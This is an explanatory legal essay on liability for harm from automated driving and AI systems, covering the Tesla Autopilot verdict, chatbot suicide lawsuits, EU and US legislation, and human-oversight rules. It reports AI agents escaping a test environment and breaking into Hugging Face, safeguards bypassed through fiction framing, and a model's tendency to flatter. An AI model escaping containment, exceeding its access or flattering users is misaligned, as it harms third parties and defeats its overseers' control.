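George McGee bought a Tesla Model S in early 2019, hoping it would help with his 100-mile drive from Boca Raton to Key Largo. On the night of 25 April he was using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed, on a two-lane road. He had pressed the accelerator to reach 62 miles an hour, overriding the system's limit of 45. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

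The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) lists the facts that neither side seriously disputed before the trial. Many of them count against McGee. He knew the car was not self-driving and that it was his job to stop at signs. He admitted he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at his speed. In the last five seconds, he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

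Other facts count against Tesla. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Chevrolet, but it didn't sound an alarm or brake. Tesla's manual restricted the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In the three months that McGee owned the car, he had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shut off because he wasn't paying attention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded this behaviour but didn't give him extra training or significantly restrict his use of the feature.

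Who could most easily have prevented the crash therefore depends on the period considered. In the last few seconds, it was McGee. In the three months before that, Tesla could have changed its software to lock him out for a week after three strikeouts, as the claimants' engineering expert, Alan Moore, suggested.

Tesla argued that McGee was the sole cause. Industry guidance for this kind of system makes the driver responsible for watching the road, much as aviation rules make the pilot responsible for a plane on autopilot. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) added that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that any safety feature "may embolden a few reckless drivers". This is close to Peltzman's argument about seat belts, but the claimants drew the opposite conclusion, that if drivers predictably relax when a machine takes over, the maker has to design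 for that. NHTSA, the road safety agency, had found that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive.

The two sides also disagreed about what the alternative was. Tesla objected that the claimants' experts never named a 2019 car with all the features they wanted: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera watching the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. That objection doesn't rebut Moore's point that any one of several changes would have prevented the crash, or the claimants' statement that Cadillac already confined its own system to suitable roads.

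Before trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of negligent misrepresentation and faulty manufacture, according to WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla*, an account from the defence side. The claims about design and warnings went to the jury. In August 2025, the jurors found that both a defect in the car and McGee's negligence were legal causes of the harm, as the law firm Hanson Bridgett reported. They put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

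| | Total | Driver's 67% | Tesla's 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for Benavides's death | $59 million | $39.5 million | $19.5 million |
| Compensation for Angulo | $70 million | $46.9 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | None | $200 million |
| Total | $329 million | $86.4 million | $242.6 million |

Punitive damages are meant to punish especially bad conduct, and the jury awarded them against Tesla alone. They make up more than four-fifths of what Tesla owes. Without them, Tesla would owe less than the $60 million settlement it had rejected, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). McGee had settled with the claimants separately.

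Blaming the driver removed two-thirds of the compensation from Tesla's bill, though Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) fairly called the result a warning that this strategy may not work with juries. If McGee himself had been injured and had sued Tesla, the same split would have left him with at most a third of his damages. For newer accidents in Florida, a person who bears more than half the fault for their own injury recovers nothing, so a user could get no compensation for a defect that wins a bystander millions.

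Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit.

Business groups filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless customers misuse it, and that manufacturers don't have to warn of obvious dangers. It also points out that a car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake unnecessarily and may be hit from behind. That risk is a good reason not to require the feature, but it doesn't justify letting a driver with 23 strikeouts turn Autopilot back on by stopping for a moment.

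Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and his counterparts in Alabama and Georgia also backed Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation. That limit would reduce Tesla's total bill to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

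The claimants also had trouble getting evidence. Tesla told them that some of the crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher recovered it. In October 2025 the judge sanctioned Tesla for deliberate violations, according to Electrek. Few people harmed by a chatbot or an agent could afford an expert to recover missing data, and the AI company usually holds the logs.

### Teenagers in distress

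Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024. He had spent months in intimate conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where people talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, and Google, which had close ties to the company.

Character Technologies argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected what its chatbots wrote. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the claims. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. VandeHei and Allen write in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that chatbots "are being treated as products, not speech", which goes further than Conway's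 ruling.

If a chatbot is a product, its maker may have to allow for foreseeable misuse, meaning use that goes against the instructions but that the maker could reasonably have expected. The parties in Setzer's case agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury applied that rule.

OpenAI bases its defence in *Raine v. OpenAI* mainly on the user's own conduct. Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in California in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and the company filed its answer in November.

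OpenAI said that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that he had told ChatGPT he had sought help from people around him without success. It also said that he had broken the terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's consent and barred all users from discussing self-harm in the ways he did or bypassing the safety measures. It relied as well on the clause under which customers use ChatGPT at their own risk. It concluded that his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" had caused or contributed to his death.

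According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers added that ChatGPT had directed Raine to help more than 100 times, and that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its warnings. OpenAI accused the family of quoting selectively and gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Raine for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to work. The family says ChatGPT suggested that he could get restricted information by presenting a request as fiction. They accuse OpenAI of releasing the model, GPT-4o, despite internal concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. According to their complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened.

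OpenAI's strongest argument is about causation, since a jury might doubt that ChatGPT caused Raine's death if he was already in serious danger. Its argument from the terms of use is weaker because minors in California can usually cancel contracts they have made, and a ban on unsupervised use by teenagers does little if the company doesn't check ages.

The claim that Raine's use was unforeseeable must meet a demanding standard. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse excuses a maker completely only if the maker proves that it was "so highly extraordinary" that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Less unusual misuse can still reduce the damages. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with clear signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The estimate came after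 Raine's death, so it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew at the time, but it makes such conversations hard to call extraordinary.

The 100 referrals support both sides. They show that the safety measures often worked as designed, but also that the system repeatedly detected the danger while the conversations continued. Tesla's record of 23 strikeouts is similar because each warning to the user also gave the company information.

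### A user who plans to kill

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University and wounded several others. Relatives of a victim have sued OpenAI, alleging that the man charged with the shooting used ChatGPT to prepare for it. OpenAI says it could not have known what he was planning, and that ChatGPT gave him widely available factual information.

If that is true, it is a good answer to the complaint that OpenAI should have called the police. It is a less complete answer to the complaint that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to notice a worrying series of questions, because that complaint depends on what a better design would have revealed. The outcome may depend on how specifically OpenAI had to foresee the harm. It could hardly have predicted this attack, but it could predict that a few of its hundreds of millions of users would plan violence. A street map publisher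 can likewise predict that some of its customers are burglars, but few people think it should pay for the burglaries.

OpenAI would find the same defence harder to use over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because it had already reviewed the suspect's violent chats and banned the account. It could not say it knew nothing, so it would have to defend its judgement that the threat was not imminent.

In *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), Florida's supreme court refused to let Wal-Mart reduce its share of the damages by blaming the unknown gunman who had shot a customer in its car park. The court reasoned that a business that negligently fails to guard against a crime shouldn't pay less because someone committed that crime. If a court applied the same rule to OpenAI, the company would owe all of the damages if it was found negligent and none if it wasn't. A user's deliberate murder might then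 not reduce what OpenAI owed, even though McGee's dropping his phone reduced what Tesla owed.

### Agents without a user

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). No customer had given the agents a task or approved their actions.

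California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still tested them in an insecure environment with too little oversight (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The complaint says that OpenAI removes safeguards from its models during testing and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. Bonta also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but then withheld the details.

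None of this has been proved, but if it is true, OpenAI had all the control that the parties in the other cases argue about. It built the agents, chose the test, set up the environment and decided how closely to watch them. Hugging Face had accepted no terms of use for the test. If Hugging Face sued for its losses, OpenAI might try to blame Hugging Face's security, but that would be difficult where the agents used a previously unknown flaw.

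OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It says it has published a detailed technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. The first argument resembles Tesla's claim that no car in 2019 could have done better. It might help OpenAI show that it was as careful as its competitors, but a common problem can also be a reason to delay a dangerous test.

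In his suit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community at large. The suit is not a claim for damages by Hugging Face. Bonta wants a judge to order changes, make the company give up profits from the practices and repay money that people lost, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would be only $200,000 for each defendant it found responsible. They would be much larger if it instead counted every person OpenAI misled.

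### Promises of safety

State attorneys general have avoided the argument about user fault in another way, by suing OpenAI over what it told the public. Florida sued first, in June 2026, and the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names both OpenAI and Sam Altman as defendants. Attorney General Uthmeier said they had ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company and put children at great risk, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Five weeks later he filed his brief in support of Tesla, arguing that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

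On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed with eight separate suits. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the suits share lawyers and large identical passages. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially to parents, when it was harmful. Their examples include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and helping with violence or suicide. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for different age groups.

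To prove deception, a state can focus on whether OpenAI's statements were misleading, without having to show that any particular teenager used ChatGPT properly. The states allege that OpenAI falsely called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable". OpenAI's terms of use could help their case, because OpenAI tells customers there not to rely on the answers and will have to explain how both statements can be true.

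Tesla's manual told drivers to stay alert, but an earlier commercial said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". Nobody showed that McGee had seen the commercial, and he said Elon Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase. But in a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself. An individual claimant has to connect the advertising to the accident, whereas a state may be able to rely on evidence that the advertising misled the public generally.

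Nine state courts will now consider many of the same claims, and they may disagree. Bernard and Hendrix also count four new private suits over harm to individuals, filed in San Francisco on the same day. The organisation behind those suits had already brought a dozen others in California, and the courts have grouped many of these into a single proceeding.

### What the company knew about the user

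VandeHei and Allen sum up product liability in two words, "foreseeable" and "knew". They warn that AI companies may regret their public statements about danger, because claimants will use those statements as evidence. They expect company lawyers to push for less candour.

Admitting that a product has risks does not necessarily hurt a company in court. OpenAI openly admitted that ChatGPT made things up, and this helped it in *Walters* because it had warned users and worked to reduce the errors. Tesla's difficulty was that it had a record of one driver repeatedly misusing one feature and had a fairly simple way to stop him. Such evidence is much more damaging than a general warning that a technology is risky.

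Tesla might have been found at fault even if it had kept no such records, because a court can still consider what a company should have known. The claimants could cite the federal investigations and the design of the lockout as well as McGee's own record.

Priya's approval prompts could produce the same kind of evidence. Suppose the developer's logs show that she answered each of the first thirty in under two seconds. The developer's lawyers would argue that she wasn't reading them. Her firm's lawyers would argue that the developer could see this too, and could have made the agent pause before it deleted a database. If a jury accepted both arguments and assigned 67% of the fault to the firm, the same split as in *Benavides*, the firm would recover $33,000 of a $100,000 loss in some American states and nothing in many others.

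## How legislation divides AI risk

So far, judges have decided AI cases mostly under rules that predate AI. Legislators can decide in advance who bears a risk, but they disagree about who should. Some laws and bills make the company that built the product pay for harm. Others place duties on the organisation that uses it, and one proposal would shield the developer when the user is a licensed professional. Private individuals have almost no duties under any of them, but they may still get no compensation when they are harmed.

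### Defective software in the EU

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* will let a person harmed by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless. It replaces a product liability directive from 1985. Article 4(1) counts software as a product, even if the customer pays nothing for it. Article 2(2) exempts free, open-source software that people develop or supply outside a business.

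The new rules cover products that first reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", but the 1985 rules continued only for products released before that date, so neither set of rules covered a product released on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) fixed this in May.

Each country also has to write the directive into its own law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's parliament had not received a government bill five days before the deadline. Until Austria passes one, an injured Austrian generally can't rely on the directive against a company.

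Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's "reasonably foreseeable use", which is wider than the use its maker intended. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that isn't unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine operator loses concentration. If a developer can foresee that people will stop reading approval prompts, it can't design its product on the assumption that they will read every one.

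A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was partly at fault (Article 13(2)), but not because an outsider's act contributed to the damage (Article 13(1)). If a stranger's planted instruction makes an agent delete someone's family photographs, the developer can't pay less by blaming the stranger. In *Benavides*, by contrast, the driver's share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed.

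Article 15 bars companies from limiting or excluding this liability by contract, so the $100 caps in AI companies' terms of use will have no effect on these claims. National parliaments can't limit the liability either.

The directive is generous to the people it covers, but it covers few kinds of loss. Only natural persons can claim under Article 5, and Article 6 limits claims to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. If an AI agent ruins a laptop that a freelance photographer uses for both work and personal purposes, she could claim for the laptop and her holiday pictures on it, but not for her clients' wedding pictures.

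### A claim over two medicines

Suppose the man who asked a chatbot about two medicines lives in an EU country that passed its law implementing the directive on time, and that the chatbot was first released in January 2027. He takes both medicines, goes to hospital and loses €9,000 in pay and treatment costs. His injury is the kind of damage the directive covers.

The man has to prove that the chatbot was defective. The developer will probably reply that the software worked and only the information was wrong. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar claim against an Austrian newspaper, which had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when it meant minutes. The court held that bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble also excludes mere information. But a chatbot composes its advice instead of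 only carrying it, as a newspaper does. Its design determines whether it asks about other medicines or looks them up in a reliable source. The man therefore has a good argument that the design was the defect, though courts will have to decide whether to accept it.

He doesn't have to explain how the model works. If he presents a plausible case, Article 9 requires the developer to disclose relevant evidence, which could include its tests on medical questions. If the developer doesn't disclose it, the court presumes a defect under Article 10. The court must also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and his illness, if technical complexity makes that defect or link excessively difficult to prove and he shows that it is likely. The developer may then try to rebut the presumption.

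The developer could point out that the leaflet in one of the boxes warned against the other medicine. If the court found the man 20% at fault for not reading it, he would receive €7,200. If his doctor had missed the same interaction, the developer would still owe him €7,200 and would have to pursue the doctor separately. The court would consider a notice under the chat window that AI can make mistakes, among other circumstances, when deciding what safety he could expect.

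The developer can escape liability under Article 11(1)(e) by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence won't help much with wrong answers or prompt injection, because everyone in the industry knows about both. It depends on whether the defect was discoverable, not whether anyone knew how to fix it. A developer could still argue that people aren't entitled to expect protection from an attack that no company can stop. The claimant's best answer would be that a company shouldn't sell an agent for reading email if it can't do that safely.

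The release date could cause more trouble because developers often put a new model into an existing app. Courts may have to decide whether the updated app is a new product or still falls under the 1985 rules. Once the new rules apply, Article 11(2) makes a company liable for defects caused by its updates, and for failing to supply updates needed for safety, as long as it controls the software.

### Security rules for products on sale

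The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security requirements that makers of connected products must meet before selling them, whereas compensation comes only after someone has been hurt. Products must have secure default settings and no known vulnerabilities that attackers can exploit, and makers must normally supply security updates for at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027. Since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026), Article 14 has required makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours.

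This regulation moves more work from users to makers than any other law here. If an agent ships with access to every folder on a computer, its maker will have to justify that setting, whereas today the user has to find it and change it. But the regulation is about security, so a confidently wrong answer about medicines doesn't breach it. It also applies much more clearly to installed software than to chatbots used only through a website.

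A customer can't sue for damages simply because a product doesn't comply with the Cyber Resilience Act, but the breach would help in a product liability claim. Under Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive, a court presumes a product is defective if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the customer suffered.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

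Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, enacted by Assembly Bill 316, has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. In its analysis *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee said it knew of no defendant who had won with this argument. Its example of a defendant who had tried was Air Canada, a company based outside California. Supporters wanted to rule out the argument before companies spent years testing it in court.

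TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that judges would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved. In September 2025 the California Legislature amended it to clarify that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence of another person's comparative fault.

That last exception preserves the argument that matters most to users, because a developer that can't blame the agent can still argue that Priya approved what it did. The ban also applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so Priya's firm couldn't blame the agent if the caterer sued. One of the bill's supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, conceded that the bill didn't make a claimant's case easier to prove.

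### The AI LEAD Act

In September 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a much broader bill, the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), which would create a federal right to sue AI developers. Under section 101, a developer would owe damages for careless design, inadequate warnings or a broken promise about the product. It would also be strictly liable for a defective product that was unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Durbin argued that the prospect of lawsuits would force companies to design for safety (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*).

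As in much of existing US law, a claimant challenging a design would usually have to point to a reasonable alternative. Developers wouldn't have to warn about open and obvious risks, but courts would presume that a risk was not obvious to anyone under 18. Section 201 would void contract terms that waive rights, restrict where or how people can sue, or unreasonably limit liability. That would threaten the arbitration clauses and class action bans in AI companies' terms, and probably their $100 liability caps.

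The bill counts financial injury as harm, while the EU directive covers financial loss only if it follows from an injury or other covered damage. Under the bill, the caterer could try to recover the value of her lost wedding contract. Priya's firm might not be able to sue, because section 301 gives that right to individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general, and doesn't mention companies. The omission may be an oversight, since the heading of section 101 refers to harm to a "business or consumer".

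A worse drafting problem concerns users. Section 102 would make a "deployer" liable as a developer only if it substantially modified or intentionally misused the product, which is fair. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, section 302 would let a victim recover from the deployer instead, and the bill defines a deployer to include someone using AI for "personal" purposes. Under a literal reading, a student could owe damages for a defect in a chatbot whose foreign maker ignored the lawsuit. The senators presumably had companies in mind, and could fix this by exempting private users.

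The bill would also apply to harm that happened before it became law. Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* raises concerns about fairness to defendants. Applying the bill retroactively can't improve the design of products that companies have already sold, although it would help the people those products injured.

PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking site, lists the AI LEAD Act as introduced, the first stage of the legislative process. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

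### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, assigns some duties to deployers. Its strictest duties cover "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose between job applicants or banks use to judge whether someone can repay a loan. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively, which includes being able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on machines.

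Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must suspend use and tell the provider. None of this applies to someone using AI for private purposes, because Article 3(4) excludes them from the definition of a deployer.

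The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Articles 14 and 26 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, but left their wording unchanged. The articles had been due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026. They will now apply to uses such as hiring and credit from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly.

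The amendments also weakened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems and not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support" the development of AI literacy, without guaranteeing any particular level. The European Union's main justification was the burden on small businesses. The public has probably not lost much protection, because short courses have done little to help people find AI's mistakes. Priya's firm would still have to support her AI literacy under Article 4, but a coding agent used on a customer database isn't normally high-risk, so Articles 14 and 26 wouldn't apply.

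Two less noticed amendments also affect how duties are divided. Article 2(13) lets the Commission relax some duties where other product laws give equal protection. These include Article 14 but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. Under Article 25, a bank that uses a general-purpose assistant to judge loan applications becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The original provider must then help, for instance by disclosing known failures, unless it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A developer could therefore shift much of this work to the bank with a single sentence in its documentation.

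The amended Article 5 divides responsibility better, but only for one kind of harm. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rule if its system is meant for this, or if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Those safeguards must cover foreseeable misuse, so a provider can't excuse their absence by blaming users. A deployer breaks the rule only by using the system to make such material, so someone who gets it by accident has not broken the rule.

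### The objection to oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can make matters worse by legitimising faulty tools. An agency can answer doubts about an algorithm by pointing to the employee who reviews its output, even if the employee rarely catches a mistake. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that employee, just as the hospital in Kroll and colleagues' example blames its nurse for the chatbot's advice.

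Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one at all, then show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would review that case before the agency could go ahead.

The AI Act is better than the simplest policies of this kind, because Article 14 makes the provider responsible for designing a system that people can oversee, and Article 26 requires that overseers have real authority. But neither article expressly requires anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch. Making overseers "aware" of over-reliance is weak protection, as is a short course on AI literacy. A provider could cheaply measure how well overseers perform by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many they find. A provider whose overseers find only one in ten shouldn't describe them as a safeguard.

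Human review can still be useful despite the objection. A rejected job applicant may reasonably want a person to hear her explanation, and an employee with time and authority can correct a mistake she points out. This kind of review starts with a complaint, which tells the employee where to look.

### Protecting developers when professionals use AI

US Senator Cynthia Lummis wants to rely on professionals much more heavily. Her bill, the *RISE Act of 2025*, would protect a developer from civil lawsuits over errors its product makes while a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it to serve a client.

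To qualify for immunity under section 4, the developer would have to publish a description of how it trained and tested the product, and the main instructions that govern the product's behaviour. It would also have to tell professionals clearly about known limitations and failures. It would have 30 days to update this information after releasing a new version or discovering a serious new kind of failure. If it missed the deadline and someone suffered harm as a result, it would lose its immunity. The immunity would not cover recklessness or deliberate misconduct.

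Lummis's two main reasons, stated in the bill's findings, are that uncertainty about liability discourages professionals from adopting useful tools and that professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use. Her office adds in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill doesn't grant blanket immunity, because developers would have to disclose information that professionals need. This disclosure is a benefit because developers know more than users about how their products fail.

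But a doctor who knows how often a tool fails may not know when it has failed. Suppose the developer discloses in the tool's documentation that it misses one fracture in 50. A doctor reads this, checks the scans as carefully as a good colleague would, and still misses the fracture that the tool missed. She owes nothing because she wasn't negligent, and the developer is immune. The patient bears the loss, although he chose neither the tool nor how the doctor used it. The developer would be immune even if it could have fixed the fault cheaply, unless leaving it in place was reckless.

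Green's objection applies more strongly here than to the AI Act, because the professional's supervision is the reason for the immunity. A better bill might keep the disclosure and replace the immunity with a defence for developers that had also taken reasonable care over the design. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still in committee. The bill would have taken effect on 1 December 2025, more than a year ago, and it too will lapse in January.

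### What became of "secure by design"

In March 2023, the Biden administration published a cybersecurity strategy that rejected the idea of the user as the last line of defence. It argued that one person's errant click shouldn't affect national security, and that responsibility should move to the organisations best able to reduce the risk. The administration wanted Congress to make software companies liable for failing to take reasonable precautions, stop them from disclaiming that liability by contract, and protect those that followed good practice, but Congress never passed such a law.

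The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promoted the same idea as "secure by design": makers should remove hazards before sale and ship products with safe default settings. In 2024 it asked companies to sign a voluntary pledge with goals such as wider use of multifactor login and fewer default passwords, and more than 250 did. CISA encouraged them to report their progress publicly, but customers gained no right to compensation if a company fell short.

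The government had more power as a buyer, and it had begun to require software suppliers to attest that they followed secure development practices. In June 2025 President Trump cancelled plans to have CISA check evidence for these statements, and in January 2026 the White House budget office dropped the general requirement, leaving each agency to decide what to ask for.

The Trump administration released its new cyber strategy on 6 March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) describes a seven-page document that favours more aggressive action against attackers, closer work with companies and a "common-sense" approach to regulation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026) contrasts it with the 2023 strategy, which gave substantial attention to regulation and to liability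 for insecure software.

There is a reasonable case for the new approach. Companies can spend a lot on compliance checklists without becoming more secure, and Fisher Phillips' *White House Unveils New Cyber Strategy to Reduce Regulation* reports that the administration wants fewer of them. Disrupting criminals also protects every potential victim, including people who use badly designed software. In Varian's contest between attacker and defender, disruption raises the attacker's costs.

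This approach does nothing about unsafe default settings, though, and a maker that doesn't pay for break-ins still has too little reason to change them. It also depends on a capable government. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* notes that the strategy imposes no new regulatory duties, and that the administration hadn't explained how CISA would do its part with limited capacity. Secure by design is now largely voluntary in the United States, while Europe is turning much the same idea into law through the Cyber Resilience Act.

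### Proposals since the Hugging Face attack

Since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, several American legislators have proposed new liability rules. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* says the senators want to hold both the makers and the users of advanced models liable. The definition of a user will matter a great deal, because a company that releases agents onto the internet should be held responsible for them, but a private person whose agent has been hijacked by a planted instruction is a victim too.

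In the House, Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). That could help the caterer. Senate negotiators have separately discussed a duty to design AI products safely (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws, so people could lose some protections they already have (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The AI LEAD Act, by contrast, would let states keep stronger protections.

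These proposals face political obstacles. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. The bills already introduced will lapse in January.

The European Parliament is having a similar argument. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have helped people prove claims based on a company's fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members called in October for a new liability law. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that people hold the manufacturer liable if a phone charger explodes in their house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish conservative, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook.

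Neither argument quite works, because the new product liability directive will already treat most commercial AI software much like the charger, and the AI Act lets authorities fine companies but doesn't create a general right to compensation. The case for another law depends on the losses that the directive leaves out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that several members of the Parliament are concerned about harm from companies' experiments. Under Article 11(1)(a) of the directive, a developer can avoid liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service, which may be true of an agent that escapes during a test.

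### Losses that no law reaches

The table shows how the EU directive would treat six losses, and how the AI LEAD Act would treat them if Congress passed it. In every case, the claimant would still have to prove a defect or, under some parts of the American bill, carelessness.

| Loss | EU product liability directive | AI LEAD Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|
| A man falls ill after a chatbot's wrong answer | Covered, if a court treats the answer as a defect in the software | Covered |
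| An agent deletes a family's photographs | Covered | Probably covered |
| Priya's firm loses its customer database | Not covered | Counts as harm, but companies may be unable to sue |
| The caterer loses a wedding contract | Not covered | Covered, if she sues as an individual |
| A landlord's software confuses a rental applicant with someone else | Not covered unless it damages her health | Possibly covered, as financial or reputational injury |
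| A developer's agent breaks into another company during a test | Not covered | Counts as harm, but companies may be unable to sue |

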